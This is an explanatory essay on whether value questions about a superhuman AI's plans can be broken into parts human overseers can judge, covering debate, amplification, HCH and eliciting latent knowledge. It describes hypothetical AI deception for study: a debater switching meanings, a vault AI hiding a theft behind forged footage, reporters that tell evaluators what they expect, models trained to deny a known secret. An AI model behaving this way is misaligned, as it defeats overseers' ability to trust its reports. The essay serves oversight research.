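# Can value questions posed in a superhuman ontology be broken into parts that humans can judge?

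## What does it mean to break a value question into parts that people can judge?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Developers commonly teach an AI what people want by asking people to rate its answers or actions. This works as long as the raters can tell good from bad, but their feedback becomes less reliable as the systems grow more capable, as Lang and Forré observe in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025).

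One proposed remedy is decomposition. A person or an AI assistant splits the hard question into smaller ones, people answer those, and a rule combines their answers into a verdict on the original question. City councils do something similar when they choose between two transit schemes by asking engineers about capacity and accountants about cost.

The remedy is harder to apply when the AI describes the world in concepts that people lack and the question is a value question, one about what is good, bad, permitted or preferable rather than what is the case. The overseer (the person or people whose judgement should decide whether an AI's answer or plan is acceptable) may then struggle to say what the question is about.

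### Goals that a better world model leaves behind

An ontology is the set of things, properties and categories an agent uses to describe the world, and the agent's goals usually depend on the same terms. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, treats a goal as a utility function, a rule that gives a number to every state the agent's ontology allows. Programmers can write such a rule by hand only if they understand the ontology, which they usually do if they designed it but may not if the agent learned it from experience.

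Suppose an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping some region at a set temperature, and its programmers defined "temperature" in terms of moving atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics. Atoms are no longer basic objects in its model of the world, and may not appear in it at all, so the old definition has nothing to apply to. The agent now has a better model of the world but, for the moment, no usable goal, which is called an ontological crisis. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis*, a wiki entry on a forum about reasoning and AI, gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that goals based on that faith no longer make sense.

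De Blanc also describes a mild crisis, in which an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor with four positions discovers that the corridor has five. The natural reading of the goal is to stand at the new right-hand end. Reading it as stopping one step short of that end, because the corridor is longer than expected, is a stretch but not absurd.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a harder case, a machine meant to make diamond. Its programmers train it to count carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Later the machine develops a nuclear model of physics, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons rather than atoms. It may then find no carbon in the model, rate all outcomes under it as equal, and act on the tiny remaining chance that fundamental carbon atoms exist somewhere. Soares regards it as an open problem how a machine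 could work out for itself that nuclei with six protons are the carbon it was trained to count. A person could at least tell it, because people understand nuclear physics too.

A superhuman ontology contains concepts that human overseers do not have and could not easily acquire, so no human can fall back on identifying the items in the new description that people cared about under the old one.

### Why an AI would ask

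An AI that notices such a gap could settle the matter alone, but we want it to ask because people teach value words from a narrow range of examples. Soares imagines a training set in which happy people get high ratings and suffering people get low ones. The simplest rule that fits these ratings may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable. A powerful system that learned this rule might build animatronic puppets, since nobody thought to include a puppet with a low rating. A safe learner would therefore have to notice the dimensions that its examples leave open and ask its operators about them. It would also need some sense of which questions matter. Soares pictures a system that spends a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and asks whether brains are necessary only long after the programmers have lost interest.

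*Reward splintering for AI design*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, treats "happiness" as a label for a bundle of features that happen to go together. An AI might learn from people who smile and also click "I'm happy with that interaction". If a smiling person then leaves without filling in the survey, or a bored one clicks at random, the AI has several reward functions that fit its training examples but recommend different things. It can act cautiously across all of them, or it can ask people the question whose answer best separates them. The answer can also change how the AI treats people. If people decide that someone with severe memory loss is not "truly" happy, they also permit the AI to sacrifice that person's happiness to other goals.

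The essay acknowledges a limit to asking people. A sufficiently capable AI can predict how people would answer each possible question, so by choosing which question to ask, it comes close to choosing its own goal and getting people to approve it. The same worry applies to any scheme in which an AI helps pick the subquestions.

### The tiny machines

An AI proposes a plan that relies on a new kind of very small machine. People have no concepts for what these machines are or how they act on the world, and even "tiny machine" is only a rough translation of how the AI represents them. When the AI restates the plan in familiar words, humans appear to be in charge throughout. A fuller description might show that the machines could easily overpower people, that computers made out of them could be steering events, and that they could be influencing how people decide what they want. The overseer must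 judge whether people would remain in control of their lives if the plan went ahead.

The example comes from Paul Christiano, who came to think it less threatening than it looks, for reasons that depend on how the AI's terms translate into human ones. Part of the question is factual: what would the machines do? The rest requires someone to judge when reliance becomes subjection, because a patient who follows a trusted doctor's advice hands over some decisions without, on most views, losing control of anything important.

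### A tree of questions

The original question, which the overseer cannot judge whole, is the root question. A leaf question is a subquestion that nobody divides further and that goes to a human judge. The aggregation rule turns the answers to subquestions into an answer to the question above them. For the tiny machines, a small tree with two levels below the root might look like this:

- Root question: would people remain in control of their lives?
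  - Could people stop the machines?
    - Who would be able to give the order to stop?
    - In trials, did the machines stop when someone gave it?
  - Would people's thinking stay their own?
    - Do people who live among the machines choose differently from people elsewhere?
    - If so, do they approve of the change once they know its cause?
  - Would people keep the decisions that they make now?
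    - Which decisions would pass to the machines?
    - Could the people affected overrule them?

The six questions at the bottom are the leaves. Under a strict aggregation rule, the answer to the root question would be "yes" only if the answers to all three questions beneath it were "yes". Under a looser rule, it might be "yes" even if people gave up some minor decisions, as long as they could still stop the machines.

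Choosing between those rules is also a value judgement. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. It splits the comparison into questions about usefulness, total cost and possible risks, then splits those into smaller questions, such as how often the service would be unavailable and what comparable projects cost to build. Someone who has all the answers must still decide how to compare the benefits and which risks to accept. People therefore make some of the value judgements when they combine the answers, not when they answer the smallest questions.

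### Four ways of using such a tree

Factored cognition means doing a hard thinking task by splitting it into small tasks, each solvable without knowledge of the whole. *Factored Cognition*, a project page by the non-profit research group Ought, gives the example of a person who has 15 minutes and a computer and can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each with 15 minutes. If every copy can call on 100 more, the second round alone can involve 10,000 copies.

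Amplification extends a person's judgement by letting them ask subquestions of AI assistants that imitate or extend that person. In the version Christiano and colleagues tested, the person combines the assistants' answers, and the AI learns to produce the combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant for the next round.

HCH, short for "Humans consulting HCH", is an idealised, unlimited tree of people who each answer a question by asking others like themselves. Nobody could run it, but it defines the considered human judgement that amplification tries to approximate.

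In debate, two AIs argue for rival answers and a human judges, often by deciding one disputed subclaim. The judge therefore follows a single path down the tree of subclaims and never sees the rest. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) base the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

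In basic amplification, a person or a model that imitates one has to think of the questions, while in debate the AIs do. This difference could matter a lot when the overseer knows too little about the tiny machines to ask anything useful.

### Three requirements

A tree can look complete and still mislead the person who relies on it. To deserve trust it has to meet three requirements:

1. People can answer the leaf questions correctly.
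2. The leaf answers, combined by a rule that people can check, settle the root question.
3. People can find a false step at a cost they can afford.

Counting prime numbers meets all three. Irving and colleagues describe a debate in which one AI, Alice, states how many primes there are below some large number and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and the opposing AI, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether one number is prime. A range of a billion numbers takes about 30 splits.

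Very little of this applies to the tiny machines without further argument. Observers at the trials might misread what they saw, which would make the leaf answers wrong. The leaf answers might all be right, but the tree might leave out the one thing that decides whether people stay in control. Or there might be a false answer among thousands of true ones that no one in Bob's role can point to. Avoiding one of these failures is no evidence of avoiding the others, so an experiment in which people answer small questions well does not show that the small questions settle the large one.

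Irving and colleagues write that a debate that focuses on one consideration works perfectly when the considerations combine by some simple operation such as addition, but they do not claim to know whether it gives the right result in general. Primes can be added up, but it is much less obvious that the ingredients of a life under one's own control can be.

### Too long, or out of reach

A question can be too hard for a person because of its length or because of its concepts, and the designers of decomposition were mainly thinking of length. Christiano and colleagues aimed at tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, where one person cannot make sense of everything there is to observe. Given a hundred-page design document, their overseer looks at small parts as needed and keeps splitting the question until each piece depends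 on isolated facts. Irving and colleagues use a similar approach for a ten-billion-pixel photograph of the sky, with debaters revealing small regions of it. In these cases, the person can understand any piece they are shown, but there are too many pieces for them to examine.

The early experiments had the same structure. Christiano and colleagues trained models on five artificial tasks, including following an item through repeated shuffles of a list of 64 and finding the distance between two points in a network. A hand-written program split the tasks in place of a person. The models learned almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers, and they needed only tens of thousands of calls to the splitting program, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of correct examples. This shows that splitting can work when the difficulty is a task's length. Christiano and colleagues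 acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks. The experiments also couldn't test what happens when the person lacks the necessary concepts, because the program could represent everything in the artificial tasks.

Irving and colleagues treat missing concepts as a separate problem. They imagine a dispute over a proof that runs to thousands of pages, in mathematics the judge has never seen. The debaters narrow it down to one inference: the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, left adjoints are unique, and so that free functor is unique. A judge who knows basic mathematics but has no idea what a functor is can still see that the conclusion follows, because that depends only on the argument's form. But, as they concede, human reasoning routinely relies on concepts that nobody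 knows how to formalise, and debates about those concepts are much harder to judge. One such question is whether people would approve of a change in their own thinking once they knew its cause, since they have to understand the cause to answer it.

Some questions fall between the two because they are merely unfamiliar. Ought gives a question about supersymmetry, a topic in theoretical physics, as an example of one that a person could not answer in 15 minutes. There are textbooks and physicists to consult, so an overseer with more time or a better choice of assistant could answer it. But no textbook covers the tiny machines, and a hundred copies of the overseer would know as little about them as the overseer does. A long document can reliably be split into shorter ones, but splitting a question about an alien concept may only produce more questions about that concept.

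## Why might every such question be decomposable?

The general case for decomposition starts from the fact that people often answer hard questions by breaking them into easier ones. Few people see the answer to 12 × 17 at once, but many can see that 10 × 17 is 170 and 2 × 17 is 34, and then add the two. Someone who can't think of a Christmas present for a friend can ask what the friend enjoys or has complained about lately.

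Paul Christiano and Andreas Stuhlmüller, who presented Ought's work on factored cognition in 2018, extend this to much harder problems. Even a person who reflects on something for a hundred years works in short stretches, and starts most of them from the results of the last one. If the person could leave good enough notes after each stretch, it shouldn't matter much whether one person or a million people did the work. A large enough tree of 15-minute tasks might then reach any conclusion that long reflection would, including conclusions about value, since people also reflect on what matters by asking themselves smaller questions.

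Stuhlmüller adds that the people in such a tree can carry out any algorithm, with each of them doing one step. To add up a long list, for example, one person takes the first number and asks someone else for the sum of the rest. So if the tree can't solve some problem, it is because the people in it have failed to find the right procedure by composing short tasks, not because they couldn't run it. They can seek help with finding it too, by first asking "What approach should we take to this problem?" and even how best to approach that question.

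Stuhlmüller considers problems particularly challenging when people normally learn new concepts over a long period to solve them. A student who reaches an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook has already built up concepts and habits on easier exercises. A crowd of strangers with 15 minutes each would have to put all of that in writing, and he wasn't sure how they could. Questions posed in a superhuman ontology look like an extreme case of this problem.

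### Two forms of the hypothesis

The factored cognition hypothesis is the claim that decomposition works for every question. It has two forms, which differ in who has to find the decomposition:

- **HCH form:** for every question, HCH gives the right answer.
- **Debate form:** for every question, there is a debate tree for the correct answer whose leaves the judge can verify.

In a debate tree, each statement rests on an explanation, which consists of further statements and the claim that together they imply the first. The judge may have to check that claim too. The set of answers that have such a tree can be built in stages. It starts with the statements the judge can verify directly, then adds every statement that these explain, then every statement that the enlarged set explains, and so on. If one unlimited debater gives the explanations and another picks which statement to pursue, the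 first can successfully defend a true answer exactly when that answer is added at some stage.

Decomposition can reduce how much a judge needs explained. For example, a short proof about linear operators on a seven-dimensional space splits into seven claims, and only two require explaining the field's own concepts. One of the others is school algebra: λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾.

The HCH form is more demanding because the people in the tree have to devise the subquestions, and a good subquestion often occurs to someone only after they have answered several worse ones. In a toy model where each answer improves a person's grasp of a problem by a tenth, 20 answers multiply it by about seven and 100 answers by nearly 14,000. Someone with a century to think can keep building on earlier answers, but each person in the tree has to stop after a few minutes and pass on a summary. Asking the tree for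 the best subquestion may not help, because finding it can be about as hard as solving the problem.

Defenders of HCH answer that the tree is enormous. If everyone consults two others, a tree with a hundred levels has about 10³⁰ members, enough to try vast numbers of decompositions, including bad ones, and keep those that work. If each round of training copied perfectly, 99 rounds would be enough to approximate the tree. This answer is fair for problems where people can recognise a good decomposition, but weaker for the tiny machines, where the overseer might not notice that a list of questions was missing the important one.

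In debate, the AIs do the searching. Irving and colleagues illustrate the difference with choosing where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. If the judge can compare any two destinations, these two statements are enough however many destinations there are, because Alice can win only by first naming a destination that Bob can't beat. An amplification tree would need something like a knockout tournament, with more rounds as the list grows. However, while debate guarantees that an honest debater can defend the right answer, a dishonest one might still be able to defend a wrong answer.

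### How a weak judge can settle hard problems

Support for the debate form comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a procedure, H, that reads the question and the debaters' statements and returns "yes" or "no". H must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. What this arrangement can decide depends on how many statements they make:

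| Statements | The answer is "yes" if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P |
| One | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

Here q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains the problems for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, as with a completed sudoku, and Σ₂P is one level above NP. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The vacation debate has the form in the third row: there is a destination x such that, for every rival y, the judge finds x at least as good.

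A small formula shows why the judge has so little to do:

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (y ≠ z)

Each letter is either true or false. Alice, who defends the formula, chooses x and z, and Bob chooses y. She sets x to true, which makes the first bracket true. Bob then picks y, and she sets z to the opposite, which makes the second bracket true. The judge puts the three values into the formula and finds that it is true. If Alice had to choose z before Bob chose y, the formula would be false, and Bob would win by copying her z. Either way, the player who is right about the formula wins, and the judge checks one combination of values out of eight. With a hundred letters, the judge would still check only one combination out of about 10³⁰.

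A standard theorem turns any problem in PSPACE into a game of this kind. Suppose Alice claims that a long computation starts in state A and ends in state C. She names the state it reaches halfway, and she and her opponent keep halving the disputed stretch, as in the prime-counting debate, until they disagree about a single step, which H can check. A computation of a billion billion steps takes about 60 rounds. Each state must be short enough to write down, which PSPACE's limit on memory ensures. Irving and colleagues list some problems this covers, including playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps.

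Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how much of a debate the judge has to read. In one protocol, Alice writes down the output of every gate in a logic circuit, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads only which gate Bob chose, its output and its two inputs, a total of 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that for any question debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

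Irving and colleagues note that PSPACE also describes what recursion of polynomial depth can solve, so amplification should in theory be about as powerful as debate. Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, argues that an HCH tree can solve every problem a computer can decide if the people in it can pass each other pointers, which are links to texts too long to read whole. A follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, argues that without pointers the tree reaches EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

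### Cross-examination

The halving argument fails when a state is too large to show the judge. Alice can then describe the midpoint only vaguely, and she can change how she interprets her description depending on which half of the computation Bob attacks, so that the half he attacks appears correct.

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe an everyday version of this from debates about physics puzzles. In one, an iceberg with a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "Its displacement" could mean that of the ice alone, which increases, or that of the ice and the air together, which doesn't. The water would spill only if the total increased. The dishonest debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which step the honest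 debater attacked, and the honest debater struggled to show the judge this in 250 characters.

Their remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question copies of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copies can't communicate with one another. The honest debater asks a copy what "displacement" covers. The copy has no information about which step will later be attacked, so it can't tailor its answer. If the copies answer consistently, the opponent is committed to one meaning, and the honest debater attacks whichever step is false under that meaning. If they contradict each other, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

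With the long computation, the honest debater asks for single bits of the states that the judge can't read. Consistent answers form a complete record of the computation, and if that record leads to a false result, it must contain a false step. In theory, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. Such proofs can be exponentially long, so the judge couldn't read them. The result again relies on unlimited debaters, who here must also be able to predict how copies of their opponent will answer.

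Cross-examination matters for superhuman ontologies because an unfamiliar concept may take far more words to define than a judge can read. It could stop a debater from quietly changing what "control" means halfway through an argument about the tiny machines, but the judge would still have to decide which meaning matters.

### What the proofs take for granted

Irving and colleagues present their result as an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. Real debates fall short of the theorem largely because of the debaters' limits. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original framework requires the honest side to simulate exponentially long computations, and debaters with realistic limits may be unable to find a false step. Hubinger also stresses that the judge trusts the outcome on the condition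 that the debaters are playing optimally, without verifying the answer. For most of these problems, the judge has no independent way to check it.

A human is also not much like a polynomial-time procedure. A reader of Hubinger's essay observed that people can solve small examples of problems that are hard in general, yet can't multiply a trillion numbers, which is in P. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, whereas people run out of time and attention at a particular size. The halving argument also works only for deterministic processes. Irving and colleagues note that if each step involves chance, a dishonest debater can choose a series of individually plausible events that add up to a very improbable outcome. Any forecast of how people would live among the tiny machines would face this problem.

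Value questions raise two further difficulties. The first is that the theorem assumes the judge makes no errors. Irving and colleagues acknowledge this, and they worry that people may evaluate arguments by what they already believe. They note that someone could easily accept that debate works for telling a cat from a dog in a photograph and still doubt that it would talk people out of a mistaken moral sentiment. Later theory has kept this assumption. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that returns 0 or 1 for any question put to it. This is reasonable for studying how many questions a debate needs, but it leaves open whether the oracle is right about when help becomes control.

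The second difficulty is that the theorem requires a question that already has a definite answer. In complexity theory, a problem is a fixed set of questions whose correct answer is "yes", and the designer picks H to fit that set. Nobody has such a set for "Would people remain in control of their lives?" Barnes and colleagues looked for puzzles with one right answer that anyone who understood the problem would see. Even in physics, several promising puzzles turned out to be underspecified, with a reasonable case for a second answer. The researchers hoped to fix such puzzles by changing the set-up. A moral question that people disagree about can't always be fixed this way, because the disagreement may be what the question is about.

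The right answer could be defined as whatever an ideal process would return. Christiano leans towards this view when he offers HCH as the best precise specification he knows of a person's enlightened judgement, though he admits it has plenty of problems. But if the right answer is defined as what HCH returns, the HCH form of the hypothesis is true by definition, and an overseer learns nothing from it. To learn something, the overseer needs a separate standard, such as what they would conclude after years of living with the new concepts, and some reason to think HCH's answer would match it.

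Experiments haven't filled this gap either. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies models trained by debating solutions to mathematical problems, and warns that tasks involving value judgements or ambiguous correctness may behave differently.

### Knowledge that people can't put into words

Some critics doubt the argument's starting point, that people can write down the results of one stretch of thinking for use in the next. A lot of what people know is tacit: they can use it but can't state it, and much of it is closer to perception than to reasoning. Suppose a socially awkward friend takes slips of paper with clever replies on a date and reads from them when stuck. It is easy to tell him to stop, but much harder to explain what is wrong in a way that would also keep him from making similar mistakes.

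Tacit knowledge may also surface only when something prompts it. A person who is quiet for most of a meeting will speak up when a colleague suggests something that failed last week. In a tree of short tasks, that person would have submitted a report and finished before the colleague made the suggestion. Losing this knowledge could be serious for value questions if people recognise humiliation or dependence when they see it but can't list the signs in advance.

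Part of the reply is that nobody has to list them. In amplification, assistants learn by imitating people's answers, so a leaf question can call for a snap judgement about a scene or a conversation. With enough examples, an assistant might learn to make the same judgement without anyone writing down the rule behind it. Stuhlmüller's example is deciding whether two sentences contradict each other. A fluent speaker can tell at once, but if none of the judges knew the language, they would have to build up the meaning from every pair of phrases. Doing this explicitly would take far too long, but he hopes that a trained model could reproduce the result with little compute. He acknowledges that this resembles early AI research, which tried and failed to write human knowledge down as explicit rules.

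Christiano accepts that people have a lot of this knowledge, but he also doubts that an AI has to represent the world as they do to be safe. He expects a well-meaning but alien system to make catastrophic mistakes only rarely. His critics think such mistakes would be common in open-ended tasks, where an assistant that has learned from human examples can still extend them in ways no human would.

Learning from examples also requires people who can judge them. Anyone can watch the awkward date and wince, and an assistant can learn from thousands of such reactions. In the case of the tiny machines, people could react only to the familiar-looking scenes the AI showed them, in which humans appear to be in charge.

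## Can a question in the AI's terms be translated into human terms?

An AI represents the world in its own concepts, so any scene it shows people, such as a street or a meeting, is a translation into terms they recognise. If the translation is accurate, people who can't understand the tiny machines might still judge the plan by its effects on things they do understand.

In 2021 Christiano set out a simple model of this kind of translation. A person has a set S of possible states of the world, where each state is a whole course of events. The AI has a different set, S′. Both receive the same observations, such as a video. A translation map c takes each state in S′ to the state in S that describes the same situation in human terms. It might group particles into solid objects, or sort plants into the kinds that people have names for.

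An AI could then answer a question q, after an observation ω, in two ways:

- **Intended answer:** it infers from ω what is happening in its own model, translates the result with c, and answers from that: Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | ω))).
- **Human answer:** it works out what a person would believe after seeing ω, and answers from that: Answer(q, P(s | ω)).

P′ and P stand for the probabilities in the AI's model and the person's model.

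### What a translation loses

Suppose the overseer's model has only two states, "people are in control" and "people are not in control", while the AI's model has four. The table covers the case where the AI has correctly worked out which of its four states holds.

| State in the AI's model | What cameras show | Intended answer | Human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle: the machines do nothing, and people's orders take effect | Orders obeyed | In control | In control |
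| Bias: the machines tilt what people choose, and their orders take effect | Orders obeyed | In control | In control |
| Fault: the machines do nothing, but a breakdown blocks people's orders | Orders ignored | Not in control | Not in control |
| Fake: the machines block people's orders and forge the footage | Orders obeyed | Not in control | In control |

In the fake state, the human answer is wrong even though human concepts are good enough to judge the situation. Anyone who knew about the forgery, which the intended answer reveals, would see at once that people had lost control.

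The intended answer doesn't help in the bias state, because c sends "idle" and "bias" to the same human state. If all four states are equally likely, identifying the state takes two bits of information. The translation keeps one bit and drops the other, which is whether the machines are active. A plan with a 70% chance of "idle" and a 30% chance of "fault" looks the same after translation as a plan with a 70% chance of "bias" and a 30% chance of "fake". Splitting the root question doesn't help if every leaf question is only about the human state, because both plans get the same answer to every question.

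Real people have richer models than this. Someone who has never heard of bacteria can still notice that Alice coughs a lot and suspect something odd is going on, although much of her illness will look like random noise to them. Christiano also points out that a strict translation sometimes forces a choice between two poor answers. If Alice has unusual bacteria in her lungs that will never make her ill, neither "sick" nor "not sick" is quite right, and a good assistant would explain the complication.

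### Carrying a goal into a new model

De Blanc's remedy for an ontological crisis uses a map in the same direction, a function φ from the agent's new model, O₁, to its old one, O₀. The agent's goal is a utility function U on the old states, so it can value a new state s by translating it into the old model and looking up its value there, U(φ(s)). If φ spreads a new state over several old ones, the agent averages their values.

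De Blanc chooses the map φ that makes the two models behave as much alike as possible, and pairs it with a second map from old states to new ones. The agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action will do, translate the result back, and get nearly what the new model predicts. The same should hold when it starts from an old state and translates through the new model. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. A program adjusts both maps to minimise the total mismatch, calculated using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

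De Blanc tried this on the corridor that turns out to have five positions instead of four. The best of ten runs matched each end to the same end of the old corridor, the second position to the old second, and the fourth to the old third. It split the middle position almost evenly between the old second and third. The agent therefore still values only the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

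The method assigns values based only on how well the two models' predictions match. If the old goal had given the second position 10 points and the third none, the new middle position would be worth about 5, whether or not the person who set the goal would agree. The method also requires a finite number of states, sensors and actions that don't change, and two models similar enough to match. De Blanc calls it ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. With a superhuman ontology, the most doubtful assumption is that the two models are similar enough.

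An agent could avoid translation if its goal concerned only its sensor readings, which it can still recognise after it revises its model of physics. De Blanc rejects this option because the agent may then manipulate the readings. An AI that gives the answers a human would give has the same weakness.

More recently, Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, identify concepts that are certain to have a translation. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable accounts for everything the two parts have in common. An agent can be sure that its variable is a function of the other agent's, whatever that may be, exactly when its own variable can be worked out from either part alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets this condition, because measuring any portion of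 the gas gives the temperature of the rest.

Control over one's life looks less promising. A person may have full say over what they eat and none over who governs them, so their control over one part of life doesn't reveal their control over the others. A translation is therefore not guaranteed, though one may still exist. Even for concepts that pass the test, the agents have to agree in their predictions and work out which word goes with which variable.

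### The diamond in the vault

Even if the right map exists, people have to get an AI to use it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows when people can't check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI runs the vault's many devices. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the sequence whose video they rate highest. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing picture of it in front of the camera.

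The AI probably could not predict that video correctly without representing the trick somewhere. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal workings to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" supposes that the person and the AI each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which the probability of each depends on the variables that point to it. The person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The AI's net might have a separate variable for what occupies each point in space. A reporter might learn to be a "direct translator", which finds the diamond among those points and sets the person's variable to match, giving the intended answer. It might instead learn to be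 a "human simulator", which feeds the video and the actions into a copy of the person's net and reports what the person would conclude.

The obvious way to train a reporter is on questions that people can answer confidently, from scenes in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is easy to see. Both reporters answer all of these correctly, so training doesn't favor the honest one. If people make predictable mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it copies those mistakes. It may also be easier to learn, because c could be very complicated, whereas a network that already models people has most of what it needs to imitate their conclusions.

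Christiano and colleagues tried to use harder examples to distinguish an honest reporter from one that imitates a human observer. Suppose a trusted person runs the vault, secretly exploits one of a hundred software flaws that people could think of, and then supplies the correct answers. An observer who thinks of only three flaws will probably miss the attack, and so will a reporter that imitates this observer. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred, gets a perfect score on these examples and still misses an attack based on physics that nobody knows.

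Next they considered using debate or amplification to help people understand more of what the AI understands. They found a counterexample even when they assumed that these methods work as well as anyone could hope. Training a network might produce some kinds of knowledge far more efficiently than any process that helps people understand the same things. A tree of questions might therefore work for everything people can learn with a reasonable amount of resources and still miss something the vault's AI knows. People could try adopting the AI's Bayes net instead, but it might have no variable for "diamond".

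The remaining option was to use training rules that favour the direct translator when both reporters score equally, for example by penalising slow reporters. Every rule tried in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" failed in at least one constructed case. Christiano gave about even odds that anyone could solve ELK in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

### Progress since 2021

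By 2026 researchers had a more precise theory of the problem and some success with easier versions, but no general solution. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest answer as the one the AI itself considers most probable, and compares it with the answer the evaluator would consider most probable. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs as well as possible will give the evaluator's answers. If the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, the AI may still learn to give the evaluator's answers.

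For example, an engineer might label pieces of code as correct or incorrect and make no mistakes. A model trained on these labels could learn to predict either whether code is correct or whether the engineer would think it is. These predictions differ only when the code has bugs that the engineer can't find.

The theorem covers training that looks only at behaviour and has no preference among equally capable AIs, so it does not rule out methods that examine a network's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables, so ELK is hard even when there is nothing to translate. They leave mismatched ontologies to future work, and ask what would count as an honest answer to a question about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the AI's model.

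Experiments give some grounds for hope. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes how Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" language models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared. Simple classifiers that read the models' middle layers could often still recover the right answer. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The most effective way to uncover the secret was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let it continue. Both experiments show that a model can hold knowledge it doesn't report. But they concern facts that people can easily state and check, so they don't show that anyone can translate knowledge held in alien concepts.

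*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality, in the hope that the model will later use what it knows about an ideal evaluator. It is a separate question whether that evaluator would understand the tiny machines or would only be a more careful person with the usual concepts.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit organisation behind the SmartVault, began studying the mechanisms that produce a model's predictions. A diamond that stays put and a forged video of one may lead to the same prediction through different mechanisms. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes using that difference to tell the two cases apart, which could work even if nobody understands the forgery. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a broader plan to detect structure as training adds it to a network, then use that structure to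 estimate how the network will behave. In *returning to arc*, Christiano, who has returned to run the organisation, calls its work on mechanistic explanations "an ambitious bet". The AI developer Anthropic still lists ELK among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, in contrast to those where public benchmarks can measure success.

### Learning from mistaken ratings

Lang and Forré model what evaluators wrongly believed and use this to interpret the evaluators' feedback, instead of making an AI tell them the truth. They assume that value is a weighted sum of features, so a rating depends on how much of each feature the evaluator thinks is present.

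Suppose working code is worth 5 points and a security flaw subtracts 8. An evaluator gives 5 points to a sound program, and also to a flawed one because they miss the flaw. A naive learner assigns flaws a weight of 0. A learner that models the evaluator's beliefs accounts for the fact that they saw no flaw in either program, so it doesn't infer a weight for flaws from these ratings. If the evaluator then spots a similar flaw in a third program and gives that program −3, the learner can solve 5 + w = −3 to find the flaw's weight, w = −8, and apply it to the flaw that the evaluator missed.

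The learner can describe the world in its own terms, as long as a linear map connects its features with the evaluator's. Lang and Forré suggest looking for suitable features inside large pretrained models, after adapting the models to mimic what evaluators believe.

This could work for forged footage, since people have clear views about forgeries they detect. It couldn't show how bad the bias state is if nobody has rated a case in which they believed machines were biasing people's choices. A weighted sum may also be the wrong formula for something like control.

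### Why modest questions might be enough

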